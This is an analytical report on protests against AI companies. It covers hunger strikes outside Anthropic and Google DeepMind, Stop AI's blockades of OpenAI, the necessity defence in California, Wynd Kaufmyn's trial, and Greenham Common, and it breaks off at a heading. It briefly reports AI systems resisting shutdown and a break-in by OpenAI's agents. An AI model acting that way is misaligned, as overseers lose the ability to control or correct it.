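Reichstadter, then 45, began a hunger strike near the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025. He set up a folding chair and a chalkboard to count the days, and took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard reported that he had fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Florida, to declare a climate emergency. When he began the 2025 strike, he was awaiting trial over Stop AI's protests at OpenAI.

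On the first day, Reichstadter asked Amodei for a meeting in a letter he gave to a security guard in the lobby. Sheremet, Trazzi and Reichstadter each put out a public statement. In his, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions", repair the harm they had already done, do everything they could to end the race towards general AI, and make sure the public knew about the danger.

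Samin complained that it wasn't clear what would make the strikers stop. That was a fair criticism of this statement, since nobody could say when Anthropic had done everything in its power. Reichstadter was clearer in interviews. He told Wilkins that he wanted the company "to either stop work, or receive an explanation" from Amodei in person, and he told The San Francisco Standard that he would fast until Amodei agreed to meet him.

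A meeting would have taken Amodei perhaps an hour, and it was the smallest thing any of the AI hunger strikers asked for. Anthropic didn't publicly respond. The company may have worried that if one man could get a meeting by starving himself, others would try it. Anyone targeted by a hunger strike faces this problem, which gives a company a reason to refuse even a tiny request. But Reichstadter had asked to hear why Amodei thought he had the right to put other people's lives at risk, and a company that says it welcomes debate about AI safety could have found a way to answer, in writing if not face to face.

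Reichstadter was also trying to reach Anthropic's staff. During a video call with Denys Sheremet, who was fasting in London, he told the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom if it held ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Sheremet also got advice on vitamins and salts during the call. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, came to sit with Reichstadter and said she might start a fast of her own.

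Samin had talked to Reichstadter before the fast began and came away thinking he had no plausible account of how it would change anything. Samin thought Reichstadter was fasting because it felt like the proper thing to do in an emergency, and called this "vibe-protesting". Reichstadter came close to confirming this in *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, where he said, "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster."

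In the same interview, though, Reichstadter offered a theory based on the Birmingham campaign of 1963, in which, by his count, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. He believed that this had changed how the country saw segregation and had led directly to civil rights legislation. If so, a visible sacrifice can move a government by shifting public opinion. But the Birmingham campaign had thousands of marchers, and police turned dogs and fire hoses on them in front of news cameras. Anthropic left Reichstadter alone, so photographers could show only a tired man sitting in a chair on the pavement.

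He had said he would continue until Amodei met him, but he stopped after 30 days without a meeting. His closing statement accused the companies of a "malignant conspiracy" that survived with the protection of "corrupt and inept governments", according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). Stopping was better for his health, but it gives the next company that faces a hunger strike less reason to believe the striker's stated terms.

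### Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet at Google DeepMind

Trazzi began fasting outside DeepMind's London headquarters on 5 September. He said he was there to support Reichstadter, though the two hadn't coordinated beforehand, according to Wilkins. Sheremet, a student, flew in from Amsterdam to join him.

Both men asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier AI models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This request was far more precise than Reichstadter's.

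Trazzi relied on this difference when he answered Samin, saying that the criticism mostly applied to Reichstadter. Samin agreed but still had two objections to the London strike. One was that a hunger strike works by making the target look like a villain for refusing, so Trazzi had picked the wrong tactic if, as he insisted, he wasn't presenting Hassabis as a villain. Someone else asked whether every protest doesn't imply that its target is doing something wrong. Samin answered that picketers can say a decision is bad, whereas hunger strikers accuse the people in charge of being willing to let someone suffer or die rather than change it.

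I think Samin has the stronger logic here, if not the better case on tactics, because refusing food until someone grants a request is unfriendly, even though Trazzi's request itself was friendly.

He also objected to the pledge itself. The rest of the industry would almost certainly never agree to halt unless the US government made it, so the promise would never take effect. Samin thought the strikers should ask DeepMind to call on governments to stop everyone. Another participant, who had doubts about hunger strikes in general, thought the demand was clever because the pledge was so unlikely to take effect. DeepMind would lose almost nothing by agreeing, and the campaign would gain a great deal of publicity. Both points hold, since the pledge was easy to grant and would have done little by itself, though a promise from one company would have made it more awkward for the next to refuse.

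Before Trazzi started, an acquaintance argued that DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. If he wasn't, DeepMind could safely ignore him, and if he was, the world would lose someone who could do more good alive. Trazzi answered, roughly, that if he went on hunger strike, other people might too. Sheremet soon did, but he announced at the outset that he would stay for "one to three weeks unless Google acts", so DeepMind could estimate when he would leave.

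Trazzi thought the fast was relatively safe, and said that medics at King's Cross had offered to help in an emergency. On 11 September, after about a week, he announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet carried on alone and ended his fast on 23 September after 16 days, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*, although Hassabis had not made the pledge.

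Trazzi said that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped on the street to offer support. Samin doubted that this meant much, because some of DeepMind's staff had been very worried about extinction for years and had kept working there. He acknowledged that the strike might give them an excuse to raise the subject with colleagues. People outside the company can't easily tell whether they have raised it.

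### The argument about risking a life

Samin worried most that somebody would die for nothing. He told the strikers that their lives were part of what the movement was trying to save, and that they would be more useful fed and rested. He didn't think risking your life for a cause was always wrong, but he thought most people who believe they face such a choice have misjudged it. He thought a community should discourage them unless they have worked out very carefully how the sacrifice would help.

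One person replied that if AI might kill eight billion people, giving up one life to reduce the chance even slightly is clearly worthwhile. But this reasoning would justify almost any act, however pointless, as long as someone can imagine that it helps a little. Another participant answered that so many people in history have martyred themselves uselessly that a flat rule against it is justified. The same person feared that someone who was already suicidal might use the argument as a reason to die when they needed help.

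That last concern deserves a lot of weight, because the person estimating how much a fast reduces the risk of extinction is the one fasting, who is hungry, exhausted and surrounded by admirers. None of the 2025 strikers whose fasts have a recorded ending fasted to the point of death, and Trazzi listened to his doctors. Their restraint made the strikes weaker as threats, but it is the main reason to think well of how they ran them.

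### Samuel Shadrach in Bengaluru

A fourth man, Samuel Shadrach, fasted in Bengaluru, India, several thousand miles from any of the companies' headquarters. Shadrach, a 24-year-old engineering graduate, streamed his hunger strike on YouTube. He said he would hold the strike outside an AI company's office if someone could solve his visa problem and find $20,000.

In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, he said he wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research. He would fast for at least 18 days, but not to the death. He might reconsider if there were more than a 50% chance that superintelligence was less than a year away. He also said openly that he wanted attention, and asked people to like, share and subscribe.

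Shadrach had ruled out fasting to death in advance, and a reader asked what pressure that left, since hunger strikes traditionally work because the target doesn't want to watch someone die. Shadrach answered that he was trying to reach the general public as well as the labs. Someone else in the discussion called the fast a costly signal, which might draw people to the arguments even if it didn't change any company's policy.

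This answer is coherent, and it makes the hunger strike a kind of advertisement, which had mixed results. ThePrint found that people who commented on his channel worried more about him than about AI. One commented on the day 12 video that the fast wasn't working and that he should find another way. His audience understood that he was suffering and wanted him to stop, much as Samin had predicted, but they missed the case against superintelligence.

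### What came of the 2025 strikes

According to Morgan, neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the protests, but Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikers. During the London strike, Trazzi offered to review it with Samin later in the year, and Samin said he would partly change his mind if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) presented a 22-minute documentary as his follow-up. He listed The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News among the outlets that had featured the protest, and said that DeepMind employees had supported it.

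That is respectable coverage for a handful of people with almost no money. Two men on a London pavement got more national attention in a fortnight than PauseAI's few dozen had managed with a mock trial in June. It is less clear whether the coverage carried a good message. The Telegraph's headline called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets", the sort of thing Samin had feared. Yet ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) quotes the article underneath as reporting that Hassabis and other technology leaders had themselves warned of the risks from powerful AI, so a reader who got past the headline would have learned something about the argument as well as the strikers.

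After the London fast, Trazzi helped organise Stop the AI Race, which took up the same demand for a conditional pledge. Futurism found Reichstadter among its marchers in March 2026. By then Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic urged AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. There is no good evidence that the hunger strikes caused either statement, but they clearly gave Trazzi a demand short enough to print on a placard and a reputation that helped him gather supporters for it.

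### Fasting against a government

In September 2026, a year after he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic, Reichstadter held another at San Francisco City Hall, this time targeting a government instead of a company.

A city government answers to voters, so it has more reason than a private company to care what passers-by think of a man fasting on its steps. But San Francisco can't sign a treaty with China, and it has little say over what a company trains in a data centre in another state. His demand in Miami had suited its target better, because local governments do declare climate emergencies.

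A much bigger hunger strike in India that summer shows how a national government can respond when it can't ignore a striker. Sonam Wangchuk, a 59-year-old activist, stopped eating on 28 June in support of the "Cockroach" movement, a series of student-led protests demanding the education minister's resignation. Police took him to hospital by force. He ended the strike after 26 days, citing a "long negotiation" over various conditions and the danger of violence, according to *Indian activist Sonam Wangchuk ends hunger strike* (Sinico, 2026). The minister was still in office and the protesters vowed to carry on, but the fast had helped to build one of India's largest protest movements in recent years, according to *Indian activist Wangchuk ends 26-day hunger strike* (Associated Press, 2026).

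Wangchuk targeted a government and didn't win his main demand either, but he did get a negotiation, which no AI striker has had from a company. He had crowds in the streets, and the authorities had to worry about what those crowds would do if he died, while Reichstadter had a few supporters and a chalkboard. The number of supporters may explain as much of the difference in outcome as whether the target was a government or a company.

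### Elliot Callender at Anthropic

Callender posted his first daily update on 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Callender had already demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI that year, Davis reported. He was protesting against recursive self-improvement (RSI), and by day eight Pho's report included a picture of a protester whose sign expanded the initials as "Really Stupid Idea".

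A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender at a table set with empty plates.

Any one of Callender's eight conditions would end the strike. Anthropic could put a warning on all its products. It could also halt all its AI research and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries. TechSpot reasonably thought that option less likely. Governments could ratify a treaty against further AI development, or California or the federal government could use executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement within their borders. Callender also asked Californians to phone the governor's office and press for a special session of the legislature.

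The other four conditions don't require anyone to give in. He would stop if civil infrastructure collapsed, if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, or if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions. These conditions address Samin's complaint about unclear endings better than anything the 2025 strikers wrote. They also put less pressure on Anthropic, because he has promised to stop if his health gets bad enough and the company can probably wait for that.

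One demand is for a warning headed "AI might kill everyone". It would explain why very different AI systems might all resist being shut down, state how long researchers have worried about extinction, and mention the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic could issue this warning without a rival's agreement or a new law. It had told investors something similar a few weeks earlier, in the paperwork for its share sale.

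Warning customers differs from listing risks in a prospectus, which people read mostly for financial reasons and where a company has legal reasons to include every danger it can think of. Callender wanted the warning to reach about 250 million users, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). If Anthropic alone carried it, its products would look more dangerous than its competitors'. Callender planned to make the same demand of OpenAI next, which would offset that disadvantage, but only after Anthropic had gone first.

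He said he could last 40 days or more, and that having to go that long would be "bad press for Anthropic" (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Forty days is close to when the Northern Irish prisoners began to die. He also said that several Anthropic employees had talked to him and were sympathetic, according to InternetUA, which relayed his account from another site. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. On 2 December, the latest day covered by a report, Callender was on his tenth day without food.

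### Specific and general demands

| Striker and target | Main demand | Length of fast | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter, Anthropic, 2025 | Stop work on dangerous AI, or have Amodei explain himself in person | 30 days | He stopped without a meeting |
| Michaël Trazzi, Google DeepMind, 2025 | A conditional pledge from Hassabis | About a week | He fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop |
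| Denys Sheremet, Google DeepMind, 2025 | The same pledge | 16 days | He stopped within the one to three weeks he had announced |
| Samuel Shadrach, online from Bengaluru, 2025 | A US-China treaty to pause AI research | At least 13 days | He had committed to at least 18 days |
| Elliot Callender, Anthropic, 2026 | Any one of eight conditions, including a warning on products | Ten days by 2 December | He was still fasting |

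Samin reasonably expected Reichstadter's strike to fail because no company would shut down its main business for one outsider. But the smaller requests, for a meeting with Amodei and for a pledge from Hassabis that would bind DeepMind only if its rivals moved too, also went unmet while the strikes lasted. A precise demand is easier for a company to accept, and a refusal is harder to explain, but so far the companies haven't had to explain themselves. They could stay silent and wait because there were few strikers, the fasts were short, and no large crowd was demanding an answer.

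## Blockades, arrests and trials

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could leave hunger strikers outside their offices, but when protesters chain a company's front door shut, someone has to call the police, who then have to decide whether to arrest anyone. Stop AI's founders were counting on this when they planned to keep blockading OpenAI's entrance until they got in front of a jury.

### The plan of October 2024

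Stop AI announced that its members would sit down in front of the gate to OpenAI's office on Florida Street, San Francisco, at noon on 21 October 2024. One of the organisers said they expected the police to arrest and later release them, and planned to block the gate again after each release until a court kept them in custody to await trial. They would then plead the necessity defence, the legal claim that an offence was justified because it prevented a greater and imminent harm. If they won, they thought they might be free to block AI offices and data centres whenever they liked, or at least to keep blocking OpenAI's until the company stopped doing harm.

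The announcement claimed that a few people repeatedly blocking entrances could easily stop the development of AGI. The organiser hoped only that a small blockade would annoy OpenAI and draw attention to it. Many other groups would then have to restrict the data, workers and hardware that AI companies rely on.

A former appeals court clerk said there might never be a trial, because the authorities usually find it easier to arrest peaceful protesters and release them than to prosecute them. The organiser replied that this was already happening, but expected the police and courts to lose patience if the protesters kept coming back.

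A bigger problem was that an acquittal binds no later court. Trial courts have to follow the rulings of appeals courts, but an acquittal would never reach one, because the prosecution can't appeal it and the defendant has nothing to appeal. Stop AI could get a binding ruling in its favour only if a jury convicted its members and an appeals court then sided with them. An acquittal might still discourage prosecutors from charging the next group of blockaders.

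Even if the courts decided that blocking the gate wasn't a crime, police or security guards could probably still move the protesters, and OpenAI could sue them for damages. The organiser hadn't thought about a lawsuit, but wondered whether it might be another chance to argue in public that OpenAI was doing harm. The organiser also said Kirchner had no money to pay damages.

These objections rule out the supposed goal, the freedom to block doors at will. The objections matter much less if the goal is publicity, which the defendants were giving as their aim by late 2025. They told KQED that they were taking their charges to court to raise awareness, and they readily admitted having obstructed OpenAI's business.

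### OpenAI's front doors

According to Reichstadter, Stop AI members blocked OpenAI's doors from October 2024 to February 2025. Prosecutors brought charges over some of the 2024 protests, so the organiser was right that the authorities wouldn't tolerate them indefinitely.

The best-documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's new headquarters in Mission Bay, about two weeks before the building's opening event. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the company's doors. Reichstadter told onlookers that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then put a steel chain through the front door's handles and locked it. He sat down in front of the door with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

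OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters they were on private property but could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain off the door.

OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, so the chain can't have kept many people from their work. A blockade needs only a handful of people, so Stop AI didn't need a weekend to draw a crowd, and a group that mainly wanted to stop research would have picked a weekday. Choosing a Saturday makes more sense if the protesters mainly wanted arrests, photographs and a trial. It also weakened their planned defence, because it is hard to argue that locking an empty office was necessary to prevent a disaster.

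### The subpoena and the stay-away order

A criminal trial is between the state and the defendant, so OpenAI, as the alleged victim, didn't have to defend its work. Stop AI's legal team tried to change this by subpoenaing Sam Altman to give evidence. Its investigator served him the subpoena in November 2025 while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, which made national headlines. Reichstadter said the blockades were the reason Altman had to testify about "consciously endangering the existence of humanity".

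Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and in December the court quashed it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it if she could use the necessity defence. Altman's opinion of AI would matter only under that defence, because the jury would then have to decide whether the danger was real enough to excuse her for sitting in front of a door and refusing to move. Altman had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", which the defence could have asked him about.

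Reichstadter was already under a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises when he announced on X on Wednesday 3 December 2025 that he would keep protesting against the company. Police arrested him outside its headquarters the next day, and on Friday he was still in the county jail without bond. The trial had been due to start that day, but the court had moved it to late January.

Stop AI's organisers had expected the courts to jail them eventually, but for repeatedly blocking the door. Under a stay-away order, a judge needs to know only whether the defendant went somewhere he had been told not to go. The order also spares the company from having to sue anyone or explain itself.

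### Pavement and private property

The First Amendment protects protesters on the public pavement outside an office, subject to rules on matters such as noise and obstruction. Because it restrains the government, not private owners, it generally gives nobody a right to protest on a company's land. In California it is a crime to stay on private property that isn't open to the public after the owner, or a police officer acting for the owner, has asked you to leave. The maximum penalty is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. A separate trespass offence covers people who enter property intending to interfere with a lawful business there.

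Whether Kaufmyn was picketing or trespassing therefore depended on the few feet between OpenAI's door and the pavement. In 2024, Stop AI's organiser believed that the gate on Florida Street opened directly onto the public pavement, so people sitting in front of it wouldn't be on private property. That might have been a defence to a trespass charge, but California also makes it an offence to wilfully and maliciously obstruct people's movement along a pavement, so a blockade meant to stop people getting past is legally risky even on public property.

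### Necessity in California

Courts developed the necessity defence for people in desperate situations. In 1974 a California appeals court held that a prisoner could use it after escaping to avoid an imminent sexual attack by other inmates. In 1998 another let a homeless man argue that he had broken a ban on sleeping in the park because he had nowhere else to sleep. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the defendant has to prove six things:

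1. He or she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. There was no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant really believed that the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed it too.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The judge can refuse to mention necessity to the jurors at all if the defence can't produce substantial evidence for each of the six elements.

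Kaufmyn's sincerity was never much in doubt, but whether her belief was reasonable is more debatable. In a 2024 announcement, Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause extinction above 99%, while the expert surveys it quoted gave figures of 14% to 30%. A jury might still think it reasonable to act on a 14% risk of extinction.

Imminence is much harder to prove. Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", but California courts have required the harm to be in the immediate future, as it was for the prisoner. The protesters can reply that it would be too late to act once a dangerous AI exists, and that nobody knows when the last chance to stop it will be. This is a reasonable argument about AI policy, but as a legal rule it would excuse anyone who sincerely predicted a catastrophe, so judges understandably resist it.

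Stop AI's organisers anticipated this difficulty and planned to testify about harms that OpenAI was already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes, as well as about extinction. But people who object to deepfakes can sue over them or ask legislators to ban them, and it is difficult to see how locking an office door would prevent one. Extinction would be terrible enough to justify almost any action to prevent it, but it hadn't yet happened.

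Many protesters' defences fail because they can't show that they had no legal alternative. In a democracy there is nearly always something else to try, even if it seems hopeless. One option is marching, which PauseAI does regularly. Lawsuits may not be much help, since Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September 2026 that lawyers were doubtful about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. But a defendant usually has to explain why elections, petitions and lobbying were inadequate too, and having tried them and been ignored is rarely enough. In *In re Weller* (1985), a California appeals court refused the defence to people who feared the destruction of civilisation and had trespassed at a nuclear missile factory, because they hadn't shown that they lacked an adequate alternative.

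In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Schoon* that necessity can never excuse people who break one law, such as the law of trespass, to protest against something else. The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador. California's courts don't have to follow the ruling, but its reasoning would cover almost any sit-in at an AI company.

### What the Hsiung ruling changed

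In April 2026 a California appeals court considered the case of activists who had prepared their legal arguments much more carefully than Stop AI had. Wayne Hsiung, a former corporate lawyer, co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. In 2018 he and several hundred others went onto an egg farm in Sonoma County and removed chickens they thought were ill or injured. He also advised activists who took ducks from another farm in 2019. Beforehand he had shown footage from the farms to a vet and obtained opinions from a law professor and a former federal prosecutor that such rescues would be legally justified.

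The trial judge did not let the jury hear a necessity defense. In 2023 the jurors convicted Hsiung of conspiracy and two kinds of trespass: refusing to leave private property, and entering it with intent to interfere with a business. The appeals court upheld the conviction for refusing to leave and overturned the other two.

Justice Teri Jackson, writing for three judges, held that the trial judge had been right to keep the necessity defence from the jury, according to the opinion reproduced in animallaw.info's *The PEOPLE, Plaintiff and Respondent, v. Wayne Hansen HSIUNG, Defendant and Appellant* (2026). News summaries differ on the court's reasoning. Hoodline's *Appeals Court Scales Back Wayne Hsiung Convictions In Petaluma Farm Protests* (2026) reported instead that the trial judge had wrongly blocked evidence that could have supported that defence.

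Jackson's main reason was that Hsiung had planned everything. He had consulted lawyers, his group had hired a vet and trained its members, and both rescues coincided with an animal rights conference. People responding to an emergency don't usually prepare this way. She also doubted that he had run out of legal options, because he hadn't used a California procedure that lets anyone who suspects animal cruelty swear a complaint before a magistrate, who must then order a search.

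AI protesters would do badly on the first of these tests. Stop AI, for example, published the date, time and address of its October 2024 blockade in advance. They might do a little better on the second, because a citizen cannot swear a complaint about a dangerous training run before a magistrate.

Hsiung won on a different defence, mistake of law. Conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a business are specific-intent crimes, meaning that the prosecution has to prove a particular purpose as well as the act. Someone who honestly but wrongly believed that their actions were legal may not have had the required purpose. Hsiung said he had believed, on legal advice, that necessity made the rescues lawful. The appeals court held that he should have been allowed to tell the jury this, even though he was wrong about necessity. It left the jury at any retrial to decide whether he had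 held the belief in good faith.

Prosecutors had argued that nobody can believe both that their conduct is lawful and that they have no choice but to break the law. Jackson called this reasoning flawed. A person can know that trespassing is normally a crime and still honestly think that the law makes an exception for them.

This could help someone who blocks an AI company's door. Reichstadter's speech about a "right of necessity", just before he put the chain on, would be evidence of what he believed. But he would have to persuade a jury that he thought he was acting lawfully, even though his movement is proud of its civil disobedience and has publicly called it that. Hsiung had outside legal opinions, but similar opinions may not be enough for the next activist. Simpson, who writes for farm owners, expects that an opinion written to order by a sympathetic lawyer will undermine a claim of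 good faith.

Prosecutors can also avoid having to prove specific intent by charging protesters with refusing to leave. Hsiung failed to overturn his conviction on that charge.

California's attorney general thought the court had conceded far too much. His office warned that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" to crimes of specific intent, and asked for an order preventing the opinion's use as precedent. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reported in July that the attorney general and Hsiung had both petitioned the state supreme court, each objecting to a different part of the ruling.

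Some other states allow the necessity defense more readily. In 2021 Washington's supreme court let a climate protester who had blocked trains argue necessity to a jury. The California judges disagreed with that decision where it conflicted with their own state's cases. Protesters who blockaded OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, would probably have a better chance in court than those who did so in San Francisco.

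### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. About 20 supporters held a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before her first appearance. The only reporter who responded to the group's emailed invitation was from Gazetteer SF. Kaufmyn blamed the low response on short notice, since she had learned her court date only the previous Thursday. She faced up to a year in jail but guessed that she would get about 30 days. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use a necessity defense.

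Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours over the sit-down blockade of 22 February 2025: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last offence also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted her on all four charges.

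It isn't clear whether Judge Michael Begert told the jurors that they could acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about the technology for years, testified as an expert for the defence. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jury wasn't persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors considered necessity. But Begert could have let Russell testify for a narrower purpose, such as showing what Kaufmyn believed, and ynet may have described the verdict loosely.

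If the jury did consider necessity, Stop AI lost despite getting much of the hearing it had wanted since 2024 and about as good a witness as it could have hoped for. Kaufmyn said Russell's testimony had made the verdict a surprise. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is strong language for a sit-in outside a closed office, although a chained exit could trap anyone still inside during a fire.

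Mishaan said that Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". That left three convictions, presumably including trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, starting on 14 August. Mishaan expected her to serve seven, because each day in jail counted as two. Kaufmyn also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

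She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The order barred her from even standing on the stretch of pavement where police had offered to let her protest. Mishaan planned to challenge this part of the sentence.

International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She may well be the first to serve a jail sentence for one, but Reichstadter had been in San Francisco's county jail the previous December. The label helped her get attention. Only one reporter had come to the press conference before her trial, but now news sites in Britain and Israel were covering her. She said she was "just focused on getting the message out", and her short jail sentence did more to publicize it than the trial did.

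Of the three co-defendants' cases, only Kaufmyn's is known to have reached a verdict. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, the day OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities attributed to him, and Judge Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. She begged him on a livestream from the steps of City Hall to get in touch. Reichstadter, who was out of jail by then, stood beside her.

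After the sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was shifting its focus from company executives to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". Rafael Mandelman, who had once attended her divorce party, was president of the city's board of supervisors, and she was especially hopeful about him.

### Arrests in Washington, San Francisco and New York

Stop AI is no longer the only group using civil disobedience to protest AI. On 10 August 2026, students with the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington building. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry and drove them to three police stations, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

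Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said her friends had chosen to risk arrest, and spoke about jobs, drinking water and tech money in elections. The protest was one of many that month, in more than 20 states, urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". A lobbying office was a sensible place to complain about the company's political influence. The students also had an easier task than Stop AI, because they didn't need a court to agree that their trespass had prevented a catastrophe. They were addressing politicians, and the arrests helped to publicise their message.

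On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the two kinds of protest took place on opposite coasts. In New York, at least four people rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square, and police quickly took them away, Wilkins reported. Stop Funding Billionaires, a group worried about the risk to pensions, complained that early investors could cash out first. In San Francisco, four people from a crowd that wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement blocked the doors of Anthropic's lobby. Much of the crowd had already gone home, but those who had stayed chanted "Stop AI!" as police dragged one of the four away.

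| Date | Place | Arrests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Several Stop AI members | Charges over some of the protests |
| 22 February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Several, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn | Kaufmyn convicted and sentenced to 14 days |
| 4 December 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Reichstadter | Jail without bond |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | 13 | Arrested for unlawful entry |
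| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq, New York | At least 4 | Police removed them from the door |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 4, including Reichstadter | A ticket, a court date and release |

A police lieutenant told Pho that the four at Anthropic would each get a ticket and a court date and then go free. Eleven months earlier, Reichstadter had been jailed without bond for protesting outside OpenAI, allegedly in violation of a stay-away order. That order covered only OpenAI's premises, so it did not bar him from Anthropic or other AI companies.

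If prosecutors take the four to trial, the defendants will have better evidence of danger than Kaufmyn had in February 2025, including Anthropic's warning to investors and the break-in by OpenAI's agents. They would still have trouble showing that the danger was imminent, because their protest coincided with a stock market launch. Hsiung's rescues had similarly coincided with a conference, and Jackson treated that kind of timing as a sign of planning rather than an emergency.

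## The protests at Greenham Common and Livermore

On one day in June 1982, police arrested more than 1,300 people outside the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons design lab about an hour's drive east of San Francisco. The largest number of arrests at an AI company's office so far is 13. At Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, women camped outside the fence for 19 years.

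A company might ignore 100 protesters because there are so few of them, or because it has less reason to listen than a government does. Greenham and Livermore help distinguish between these explanations, because both campaigns confronted governments and drew much larger crowds than AI protests have. Neither government gave in while the crowds were there.

### The walk from Cardiff

In December 1979 the NATO countries decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in western Europe. They wanted to match the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles, and they offered to negotiate with Moscow in the meantime. Britain agreed to take cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar, and planned to keep 96 of them at Greenham Common.

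Ann Pettitt, who had a smallholding in Wales, read about the plan in a newspaper and was outraged. She and a few other women organised a walk of about 120 miles from Cardiff to the base. About 36 women set out in late August 1981, with a few men and children, and arrived on 5 September. They asked the government for a televised debate about the missiles, and some chained themselves to the fence, much as suffragettes had chained themselves to railings.

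The women at Greenham Common asked the government for a televised debate, a small request like Reichstadter's for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive. The government didn't grant it either, so the women stayed. They hadn't planned to found a camp, and an hour of televised debate might well have sent most of them home. Refusing a small request is usually the safe choice for the target of a protest because the protesters will probably give up, but Greenham was an exception.

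In February 1982 the protesters decided that only women could live at the camp. Many of the women said they were protesting as mothers, on behalf of their children, and newspapers asked why they weren't at home looking after them. Pubs near the base refused to serve the women, and gangs of local men attacked the camp. Some residents of Newbury, the nearest town, formed a group called Ratepayers Against the Greenham Encampments. Others brought the women food and let them use their baths.

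The first blockade of the base, in March 1982, involved 250 women, and police arrested 34 of them. The AI protests have reached roughly that scale. On 12 December 1982, 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence and hung photographs of their children on it.

A crowd can evidently grow very fast, but the Greenham protesters had some advantages. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament already had a large national membership, and most people in Britain knew what a nuclear bomb does. The government had also announced where and when the missiles would arrive, so protesters knew they had about a year left to stop them. No AI company can say when superintelligence will arrive, and protesters who guess a date risk looking foolish if it passes without superintelligence.

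### Getting through the fence

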